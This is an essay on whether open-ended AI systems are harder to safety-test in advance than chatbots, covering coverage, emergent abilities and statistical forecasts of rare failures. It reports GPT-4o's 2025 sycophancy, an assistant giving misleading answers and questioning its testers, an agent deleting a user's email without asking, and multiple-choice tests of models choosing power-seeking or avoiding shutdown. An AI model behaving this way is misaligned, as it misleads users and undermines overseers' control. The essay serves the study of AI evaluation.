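# Whether open-ended AI systems are harder to assess in advance than general-purpose language models

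## What the dispute is about

Open-ended AI systems are meant to go on producing new things for as long as they run. Several researchers have argued that this makes it unusually hard to judge their safety before anyone switches them on, because nobody knows what they will produce. One reply is that the language models behind ordinary chatbots also write things nobody expected, so it is not clear what extra difficulty open-ended systems pose.

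### Two sorts of system

A general-purpose language model is a program that has learned from a very large and varied body of text and answers whatever request a person types. For example, someone might ask a chatbot that uses one to write a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. The model writes the letter piece by piece and partly by chance, so a second attempt produces a somewhat different letter. In the simplest case, writing the letter does not change the model.

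A program that invents a dinner recipe every night can be an open-ended system. It keeps its old recipes in what researchers call an archive, and discards any new recipe that is too similar to one already there. This rule is a novelty objective, which selects outputs for differing from earlier ones. The program is open-ended for the cook who uses it as long as the recipes keep surprising the cook and the cook keeps learning from the surprises.

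The reference to a particular observer comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which calls a system open-ended if its products are both new to an observer and something the observer can learn from. The paper's example is a program that designs aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs surprising and comes to understand them. A mouse would find them new but learn nothing, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft would understand them but find nothing new.

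A language model trained on a fixed body of text is not open-ended under this definition, because an observer who had learned everything in that text would eventually stop being surprised by the model. But Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that such a model can look open-ended to people, who cannot remember that much text. They also acknowledge that the body of text is no longer fixed if developers keep retraining the model on new data.

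### Testing before release

Assessment in advance means judging, before a system runs or is released, whether its outputs will be acceptably safe. The evaluator cannot inspect future outputs, so she tests a sample and uses the results to judge the rest. The results apply only to future outputs that resemble the tested ones closely enough, and coverage is the share of future outputs that meet this condition.

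Suppose a food inspector cooks fifty of the program's recipes, all stews and roasts, and finds them wholesome. If ninety of the next hundred recipes are similar stews and roasts, coverage is 90 per cent. The other ten may also be good, but she cannot infer that from the fifty she tried. High coverage does not guarantee safety. If the fifty dishes had made her ill, coverage would still be 90 per cent, and she would have learned that most of the next hundred were bad.

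Deciding what counts as "closely enough" takes judgement. For example, two bean stew recipes can be identical except that one leaves out the step of boiling the kidney beans properly, and that omission can put people in hospital.

### What "novel" can mean

A stew made with parsnips instead of carrots may be a dish that nobody has cooked before, but it is still a new instance of a known kind. If the program proposes hanging raw sausages in the cellar for six weeks, it has produced a new kind of food, with hazards that the inspector never tested for.

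Neither description shows whether anyone could have judged the recipe's safety beforehand. An output is unanticipated if no evaluator foresaw it, and unassessable if nobody could have judged its safety, even roughly, before it appeared. An output can easily be unanticipated without being unassessable, though people who argue about novelty in AI tend to infer the second from the first.

An evaluator can sometimes judge whether a system is safe without predicting exactly what it will do. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is an example. Hughes and colleagues treat it as a textbook open-ended system because during training it kept finding ways of playing that human professionals would rarely have tried but that still won. No evaluator foresaw those moves, but each one only placed a stone on a board, so an evaluator could have said before the first game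 that none would injure anybody.

Go is an easy case for assessment because the rules limit what the program can do. A program that proposes drugs or acts on the internet has no comparable limits. Evaluators who cannot predict what a system will produce may still be able to establish something about the full range of its possible outputs, though how much they can establish will vary by system.

### The two arguments

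The reply about chatbots, which can go by the name of the shared-problem view, comes to this:

1. General-purpose language models produce outputs that no evaluator anticipated.
2. What makes an open-ended system hard to assess in advance is that it produces outputs that no evaluator anticipated.
3. If two systems are hard to assess for the same reason, the second poses no problem that the first did not already pose.
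4. So open-ended systems add nothing new to the problem of assessment in advance.

Few people would deny the first premise. The second matters most, because it assumes that systems are hard to assess only because their outputs are unanticipated. If the difficulty instead comes from tests that cover too little of a system's behavior, or from outputs that evaluators cannot assess, then tests can be much more informative for one system than for another, even if both surprise their evaluators equally often. The third premise ignores differences of degree, which can be large enough to call for different treatment.

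Even if open-ended systems were no harder to assess in advance than general-purpose language models, that would be little comfort. If evaluators cannot judge beforehand what a chatbot will write, equal difficulty would mean that they can assess neither kind of system.

The special-problem view starts from coverage:

1. Test results carry over only to outputs that resemble the tested ones.
2. An open-ended system favours outputs that differ from its earlier ones.
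3. The tested outputs are among the earlier ones, or closely resemble them.
4. So the system's own selection carries it away from what evaluators tested, and coverage falls as it runs.
5. A general-purpose language model has no rule of this sort. It surprises evaluators through chance and through the odd things people ask of it, and nothing in it pushes coverage steadily down.
6. So open-ended systems pose a problem for assessment in advance that general-purpose language models do not.

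In the kitchen example, the inspector's fifty stews go into the notebook, and the program then rejects any new recipe too similar to them. The better her sample represented the early recipes, the more certain it is that later ones will differ from it.

This argument has weaknesses too. Its second premise is false of some systems that count as open-ended. AlphaGo, for example, was trained to win and was not rewarded for playing differently from before. The argument's conclusion that coverage falls also assumes that outputs which differ by the system's measure differ in ways that matter for safety. A recipe program that measures novelty by spices could produce new recipes for years, all of them stews. Finding out whether real novelty objectives behave like this would require measurement.

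### Who holds which view

People who see a distinct problem with open-ended systems have mostly compared them with something other than a chatbot. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) compared them with AI that engineers assemble by hand from separately invented parts. He proposed writing an algorithm that would generate general AI by learning the network designs, learning rules and training environments for itself. He thought the largest ethical worry peculiar to this route was that it is "by definition, attempting to create a runaway process". A scientist might combine the right ingredients without noticing and find out only afterwards, although Clune considered this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress first. He also thought that designers would have less control over the values of the resulting AI, and that they would probably end up with "a very large black box".

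Clune then softened his concern about the black box. He wrote that even the small networks of 2019 were inscrutable, and that large, intricate hand-built networks may be so hard to understand that any extra obscurity in generated ones makes no difference. This is close to the shared-problem view, but it applies only to how well people can understand a network's internals, and doesn't address his worries about sudden success and weak control.

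In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain the weak control by distinguishing what the experimenter wants (the ideal objective), the pressure that drives the search (the explicit incentives), and what the resulting agents pursue (the agent incentives). In ordinary directed search, the explicit incentive nearly matches the ideal objective. For example, an engineer who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is often a guess about which conditions will produce something good. Their model is biological evolution, which rewarded survival and reproduction, without selecting for intelligence specifically, and produced humans, who want food and sex but have invented birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter to someone regulating an economy, and infer that safety may be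 harder to secure than in directed search.

They do not claim more than this. Breeders made foxes tame within thirty generations, which suggests that people can steer the products of an open-ended process. But the cane toads that people released in Australia to deal with another problem did not solve it and wrecked local ecologies. It is also unclear how well the contrast fits language models. Developers first train these models to predict text, which does not directly express the goal "be a helpful assistant", though later training rewards helpfulness more directly. Steering a system also differs from assessing it. An evaluator can be sure that AlphaGo will do no harm without controlling how it plays.

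In 2024 Hughes and colleagues wrote that open-endedness brings risks beyond those of foundation models, the broad class that includes language models. In support they cited Ecoffet and colleagues, who had compared open-endedness with directed search rather than with foundation models. They added that open-ended systems often lack well-defined objectives and are "increasingly unpredictable by design".

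Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case that open-ended AI poses a distinct problem, in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that its risks differ in kind from those of static or task-bound models, because a system driven toward novelty moves ever further from what its observers have seen. Six of the ten rows in their table contrasting the two bear on assessment. In the table, "distribution shift" means a change between the conditions or outputs that evaluators tested and those that come later.

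| | AI safety in general | Open-ended AI |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Fixed or explicitly specified | None fixed; goals emerge from the process |
| Time span | Finite, or in separate episodes | Long, possibly without end |
| Predictability | Partial, given a known objective | Structurally unpredictable, because novelty continues |
| Evaluation | Once, or at intervals | Continuous |
| Distribution shift | Usually bounded, or specific to a task | Arises from within the system, without bound |
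| Traceability | Results often reproducible | Results hard to reproduce or to attribute |

The middle column describes a system with one job, such as a robot arm that stacks boxes. The chatbot that writes to landlords fits it badly, since anyone can ask it for anything. A defender of the shared-problem view could therefore accept much of the table but argue that the chatbot belongs nearer the right-hand column. Sheth and colleagues do not address this objection. They respond instead to the views that groups of agents may regulate themselves, that open-ended methods can make other systems more robust, and that attempts to constrain open-ended systems may prove futile or too costly.

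They concede part of this. Many present systems, they write, lie on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents, and several of the risks appear "in attenuated form" in systems that adapt only partly, such as language models with a lasting memory. In one of their examples, an agent built on the OpenClaw software began deleting a user's email after it condensed its working memory and lost an instruction to ask first. The reported incident involved no search for novelty, so it is rather weak evidence about open-endedness, though it is good evidence that agents doing long tasks are hard to predict.

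On the other side, the first premise has a clear published source. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue that a language model's overall performance improves predictably as developers scale it up, but that its specific capabilities, inputs and outputs cannot be predicted. They call the inputs and outputs "open-ended", meaning that the model accepts any request and its answers are hard to foresee. This is a much weaker property than the one Hughes and colleagues define. Ganguli and colleagues draw no conclusion about systems that search for novelty.

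Nobody appears to have defended the shared-problem view in full in print. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah came closest. In a 2019 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that Clune's proposal closely mirrors mesa-optimization, a danger safety researchers had already described, in which training produces a model that is itself an optimizer with its own aims. The only difference he saw was that Clune's designers would produce one intentionally. A year later Shah (2020), in *AI safety research problems in the AI-GA framework*, discussed the paper by Ecoffet and colleagues. He expected safety work for open-ended search to look very similar to safety work for general AI built by deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. He saw "differences in difficulty" between the two but thought the problems to solve were the same. His comparison was with reinforcement learning,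 and he did not argue from unanticipated outputs. His wording is also compatible with open-ended systems being the harder case.

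## How language models produce outputs nobody anticipated

The shared-problem view starts from the premise that ordinary language models already surprise their evaluators, which they do in several ways. A model can write a sentence nobody has written before, answer a kind of request that no tester thought of, or turn out to have a skill that smaller models of the same design lacked. Evaluators can do more about some of these surprises than others.

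### Sampling from a vast space of texts

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text, and the probabilities of all possible texts make up the model's output distribution.

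With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 choices for each token in a text, so there are 2.5 billion possible two-token texts. For texts of 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, the number is 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Nearly all of these texts are gibberish that the model would practically never write, so the figure overstates the evaluator's difficulty. But if only two tokens were plausible at each step, there would still be 2¹⁰⁰ possible texts, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A team that read a billion of them every second would need roughly three thousand times the age of the universe to finish. Language models often repeat themselves, but not nearly enough to make reading every output feasible.

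An output that nobody has seen before is not necessarily hard to assess. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so a thorough shuffle almost certainly produces a new one, yet everybody knows beforehand that it will be harmless. The difficulty depends on how many of the possible outputs differ in ways that affect safety. A letter to a landlord about a boiler can be written in an enormous number of ways, and an evaluator who has read fifty versions has a fair idea of the rest. The many outputs that are each very improbable are harder to assess, because a few of them may be of a different kind altogether.

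In a mild example, Ganguli and colleagues asked an AI assistant to tell them something offensive. It responded with a list of offences by other AI systems and got some of the facts wrong. When they asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading answers and questioned their authority to ask. Nobody could have predicted that particular exchange. But the researchers also measured how often models wrote rude or disrespectful text, and found that toxicity rose smoothly with model size. An evaluator could therefore have estimated how toxic the next larger model would be without predicting its specific insults. How far such estimates extend to very rare behaviour is a harder statistical question.

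### Requests that nobody tested

Language models produce unanticipated outputs partly by chance and partly because users choose the inputs. The makers of AI Dungeon, a video game, adapted the language model GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players soon found that with the right inputs they could get the game to discuss any topic, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3. An evaluator who had tested the game only on the fantasy scenarios its makers intended would have missed much of what players did with it.

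A model with very many users will constantly receive requests that nobody tested. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from spring 2025, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a million of them made a request unlike any the testers had tried, that would be 500 people a week.

To show that such requests can bring out abilities nobody knew about, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime, a task the researchers think no language model should perform. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whom a risk-scoring program called COMPAS had already rated. They gave models of increasing size the same short descriptions that an earlier experiment had given to human volunteers. The largest model was right 63 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for COMPAS.

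The model also reproduced the program's racial bias. Among defendants who did not re-offend, COMPAS had wrongly predicted re-offending 1.92 times as often for Black people as for white people. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included it, although the model's false alarm rates were lower than those of COMPAS for both groups. Ganguli and colleagues warn that the records themselves contain errors and biases, so the exact figures call for some caution. The models could do the task about as well as a program built for it, though no one had set out to give them that ability.

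The experiment is good evidence that a finished model can have abilities that nobody has noticed. But it is also an example of successful assessment, which makes it weaker support for a pessimistic conclusion. Once somebody thought of the question, existing records and prompts were enough to answer it.

Users can also change what they ask for over time. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. This distribution shift counts against the special-problem view's claim that nothing steadily reduces a language model's coverage, because users can move away from what evaluators tested even if the model stays the same. But users, unlike a novelty objective, do not favour requests *because* they are new, and an evaluator who can see recent requests can update her tests to match.

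### Abilities that appear abruptly

Developers can forecast quite accurately how a language model's loss will fall as they add computing power, data and parameters. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, whose count is the usual measure of its size. Ganguli and colleagues contrast this predictable improvement with sudden jumps in particular skills. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 per cent right and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 per cent right. They found a similar jump in DeepMind's Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the full 280-billion-parameter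 model scored 60 per cent.

A language model's skill at a specific task is harder to predict than its average performance across all text, just as the weather is harder to predict for a given day than for a season. Addition makes up a tiny part of the text a model might have to predict, so the model's skill at it can jump without noticeably changing the average.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) introduced the usual name for such skills. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

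The main objection comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who argued in 2023 that the jumps may be artefacts of how researchers keep score. Consider a sum with a four-digit answer, where the model earns a point only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. Now let p rise from 30 to 53 to 95 per cent. The share of correct answers goes from under 1 per cent to 8 and then to 81, which is almost exactly the GPT-3 pattern. I.e. a fairly steady improvement in the digits can look like a sudden gain in arithmetic. (These values of p are invented to make the point, and real models' errors are not independent.)

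The objection does not explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) rescored MMLU and a second exam, C-Eval, with two measures that give partial credit: the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth. Performance still began to improve only once loss had dropped below a certain level, so these finer measures would not have given an evaluator early warning on either exam.

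Later work has not settled the matter. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) rejects both the claim that all emergence is a mirage and the opposite claim, arguing that the answer depends on the task and on how the model learns. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether a skill that improves smoothly on a finer measure should still count as emergent. It also cites evidence that two models can predict text equally well yet differ dramatically in such skills after a distribution shift, so loss does not reliably predict these skills either.

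*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports experiments on Pythia, a family of language models, in which chance partly determined whether a model of a given size had a skill. Models that differ only in their random starting values can differ in their skills, even though loss falls smoothly throughout training. Larger models acquire skills faster on average. The researchers could also bring out a skill before it arose naturally by intervening on a few of the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. This might one day give evaluators advance warning of a skill, at least if they already know to look for it. As late as October 2026, a textbook treatment, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

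This dispute matters less for assessment in advance than one might expect. Sometimes the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, because a computer virus that almost works does no damage. Sudden jumps in ability are mainly a problem for people who want to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it. Once the model exists, an evaluator can test in a few minutes whether it adds three-digit numbers. She will miss a skill only if she does not think to test for it, whether it appeared abruptly or gradually.

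### A fault that the tests missed

OpenAI's second post on sycophancy describes one such failure in the company's own model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI traced the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for responses that users had given a thumbs-up. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

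Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

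This behaviour was hardly unanticipated. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for its models explicitly discourage it. The trial with users was also poorly suited to detecting it, since people tend to like being flattered. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy to its release tests, which suggests that it was possible to test for.

### Discoveries in 2026

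Several results from 2026 are much better examples of outputs that nobody anticipated. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős proposed that, among n points in the plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. For infinitely many values of n, the model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

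According to OpenAI, this was a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built a program around it to search through proof strategies. But it ran the model on a collection of Erdős problems, which raised the chance that the model would solve at least one. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that staff gave the model this problem about two weeks before the announcement. Outside mathematicians checked the proof within that time. One of them, Daniel Litt, quickly convinced himself that it was correct.

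Litt was writing in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026), a collection of comments that also helps explain why the result was a surprise. Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Thomas Bloom had put it on a list of the ten best Erdős problems in April and did not expect an AI to solve it a month later. All the tools were already in the literature, but in Bloom's view a human would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, doubt Erdős, persist with an unpromising generalisation of Erdős's own construction, and know the relevant number theory.

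The Jacobian conjecture fell in July. It concerns rules that move points around in space using polynomials, which are expressions made only of sums and products. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a rule stretches space near each point. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that if this number is the same everywhere and not zero, another polynomial rule can always undo the first. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a rule in three dimensions for which this is false:

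F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Readers can confirm this shared value by hand. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called the check extremely quick and thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find such an example.

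*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) dates its computer-checked proof to 20 July, a day after the World Cup final, during which Fable had been working. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that another such check already existed when he woke up that morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) dates a geometric explanation to 23 July.

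Fable 5 was a general model already available to the public. It is less clear whether Alpöge simply asked it or built some kind of search around it. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, published in the days after the announcement, noted that he had not disclosed how he prompted it.

There is no such doubt about HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents so that even a quantum computer could not forge the signature. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher set several copies of the model Claude Mythos Preview to work together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to exploit it. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.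 The attack uses a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics to halve the effective length of its keys. For the smallest version, this reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸.

Others could check the attack quickly because it comes as a program that recovers keys from a weakened version of the scheme. A Qtonic Quantum company newsletter (2026) reports that a cryptographer independently confirmed the attack within about five hours of its publication on 28 July, and that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next morning. The designers had known of the attack since June, when Anthropic shared it with them.

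A second result in the same announcement took far longer to check. Mythos Preview took a week to find a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was right, because even the improved attack is far too slow to run. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary, argues that checking has become the bottleneck, since models are still better at producing plausible results than correct ones.

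### Unanticipated, but unassessable?

The first premise of the shared-problem view is true, since a system can produce outputs that astonish experts without searching for novelty. But for most of these outputs, an evaluator could have made at least a rough judgement of safety beforehand.

Like AlphaGo's moves, OpenAI's results on the Erdős problems and the Jacobian counterexample were surprising but predictably harmless. Before seeing either result, an evaluator could have said that the output would be mathematics, correct or not, and that reading it would injure nobody.

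HAWK is a harder case, because a method for forging signatures can do real damage. An evaluator would have had to judge how much harm breaking the scheme would cause and how likely the model was to break it. The harm was easy to judge, since nobody was using HAWK yet. She also had more evidence about the likelihood than the surprise at the attack suggests. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown that anyone who knew a symmetry of this sort could halve HAWK's security. Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a human reached similar results later the same week. Anthropic calls the attack an expected result, because the standards process is meant to find such weaknesses.

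To know in advance whether the symmetry could be found, she would have had to find it or prove that nobody could. Predicting some outputs is as hard as producing them, which is a serious argument that a system cannot be assessed in advance, and the best one these cases offer. But she could have given useful advice without knowing this. Before the model started, she could have made the rough safety judgement that it had a fair chance of breaking a scheme of this kind, and so should not be given one that banks rely on.

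Language models can be assessed even though they produce outputs nobody anticipated. Defenders of the shared-problem view therefore cannot use these surprises to show that chatbots are already beyond assessment. The other side cannot conclude that nobody can assess open-ended systems just because those systems are unpredictable. They need a further reason why unpredictability would prevent assessment when a system selects for novelty.

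People checked most of the discoveries quickly, but this is not reassuring, because the checks established that the results were correct, and a correct attack on a signature scheme is more dangerous than a mistaken one. The danger from the HAWK attack was limited because the output went first to a researcher, who could hold it back while the designers were warned. A chatbot's advice goes straight to the person who asked for it, and sycophantic responses reached users this way for several days in April 2025.

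## How testers estimate what they have not seen

Statisticians have standard ways of judging unseen cases from a sample, and an evaluator can use them without predicting a single answer.

### When no test has failed

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 requests at random from those people send to a chatbot, reads the answers and finds nothing harmful. She can rule out a high rate of harmful answers, because a chatbot that often gave them would probably have done so at least once in 1,000 tries. She cannot conclude that the chatbot never gives them.

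If each answer is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 1,000 harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.3 per cent, this is just under 5 per cent. So if the true rate were 0.3 per cent or higher, a tester would have at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a harmful answer among the 1,000. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

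A rate of 0.3 per cent would mean about 3,000 harmful answers in a million uses. There may be far fewer, or none, but her test cannot rule out 3,000. To lower the bound to one in a million, she would need about three million answers, all harmless, and even then she could not rule out a thousand harmful answers in every billion.

The rule also assumes that she picked the requests at random. Many safety testers instead write requests designed to make a model misbehave. If 1,000 such attempts fail, that is probably more reassuring than 1,000 harmless letters about boilers, but the bound then applies only to attempts of that sort, not to ordinary use.

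### The chance of a new kind of output

She might also want to know how much of the chatbot's behaviour her sample has missed. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Ecologists have the same problem when they have trapped butterflies for two years and want to know how many new species they would catch in another two.

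The evaluator sorts her 1,000 outputs into kinds and counts the kinds that came up exactly once. If there are 50, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next output is of a new kind is 50/1,000, or 5 per cent.

She can see why by comparing each output in the pile with the other 999. Exactly 50 will be the only output of their kind. So 5 per cent of her outputs would each have been new to someone who had seen the other 999, and the next output should have about a 5 per cent chance of being new to her. If she can learn enough about a kind by testing one output of it, her coverage is about 95 per cent.

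She also knows something about the remaining 5 per cent. The 50 outputs that were the only ones of their kind are a small sample of what new kinds are like, and all 50 were harmless. By the rule of three, at most about 6 per cent of new-kind outputs are harmful. That is 6 per cent of 5 per cent, or 0.3 per cent of all outputs, which is no more than the bound she already had for the chatbot as a whole. By this rough argument, an evaluator can put an upper limit on the danger from outputs that nobody anticipated.

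The estimate depends heavily on what she counts as a kind, and a very narrow or very broad definition makes it useless for judging safety. If outputs must match word for word to be the same kind, nearly all 1,000 will be unique, and she will expect almost every future output to be new. If she instead counts everything written in English as one kind, she will expect almost no new kinds.

As long as a chatbot and its users stay the same, a tester should find new kinds of output less often as she collects more, because she will already have seen the common ones. A recipe program that rejects anything similar to its earlier recipes is designed to prevent this decline.

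### Forecasting the worst request

The rule of three does not distinguish between a request that a model always refuses and one that it refuses 99 times in 100. A tester who sends each request once will usually see both refused. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, use this difference to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. They point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while language models in public use answer billions a day.

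A request's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate it by sending the same request many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so researchers try to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of requests than they tested.

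With 1,000 tested requests, the highest elicitation probability is an estimate of the level that one request in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is an estimate for one in 100. The ten highest values together show how the level rises as requests get rarer, and the researchers extend this trend to estimate the level for one request in 100,000.

Testers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), before extending the trend, because extending the probabilities directly can give impossible values. For example, if the worst probability is 0.001 among 100 requests and 0.01 among 1,000, continuing that tenfold growth would give a probability of 10 among a million. Here, −log p is zero when the behaviour is certain and grows without limit as it becomes less likely. Taking the logarithm again and reversing the sign gives a score that rises with p and can be any number, positive or negative.

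They expect these scores to form a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution. If that type is Gumbel, the score of the worst request rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues give an informal argument, not a proof, that language models belong to the Gumbel case, based on how steadily a model's loss falls with more training. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores by least squares, extend it to make forecasts, and then check whether the forecasts come true.

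A straight line in the scores means that −log p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in requests. In the example above, it shrinks from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. Two more steps of the same size give a forecast of about 0.13 for the worst of 100,000 requests. (This example draws the line through two points to keep the arithmetic short.)

| Number of requests | Worst request's probability | −log p | Score |
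|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 6.9 | −1.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 4.6 | −1.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 (forecast) | 3.1 | −1.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.13 (forecast) | 2.0 | −0.72 |

An evaluator who sent each of the 1,000 requests once might well have seen no failures. From the forecast, she would learn that a set of 100,000 requests probably includes one that produces a failure about one time in eight.

### How accurate the forecasts were

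The researchers first tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They had a model generate 100,000 requests for each of 19 substances, then split these into small test sets and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 requests that represented public use. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating answers.

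The forecast for the worst request came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time. This rose to 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Since 72 per cent of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average gap between forecast and truth was under 0.02.

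The direction of the errors also matters for safety, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. This method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for the bell curve. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so this one tends to overestimate, which is the safer error.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment, in which they generated whole answers and checked whether these contained the key piece of information. In some cases, no test request worked more than half the time but a request in the larger set did. The method predicted this in 75 per cent of those cases.

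A further experiment examined risks that can arise without malicious users. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions with which a company adapts a model to a job such as giving legal advice. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average, and were too low about 24 per cent of the time. The average error was 0.14 when no tested system prompt had made the model favour the bad option, which is when a developer would need a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what it does when it can act freely.

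A large set of requests can be dangerous even if each one is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If a million people each send a request with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them gets one is about 63 per cent. The researchers also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 requests.

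These results are impressive for behaviour that the tests may never have shown, but the largest sets were at most a thousand times the size of the test sets. The researchers hope the line continues to millions or billions of requests, but have not checked because it would cost too much. Suppose one request in 50,000 contains an obscure trick that always works. A test set of 1,000 has only a 2 per cent chance of including such a request, and the ten highest scores among the other requests may give no sign of the trick.

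### The assumption behind all three methods

The rule of three, the Good-Turing estimate and the forecasts of Jones and colleagues all assume that tested and future cases come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing their test sets and their larger sets from a single pool of requests. They did not study what happens when the distributions differ.

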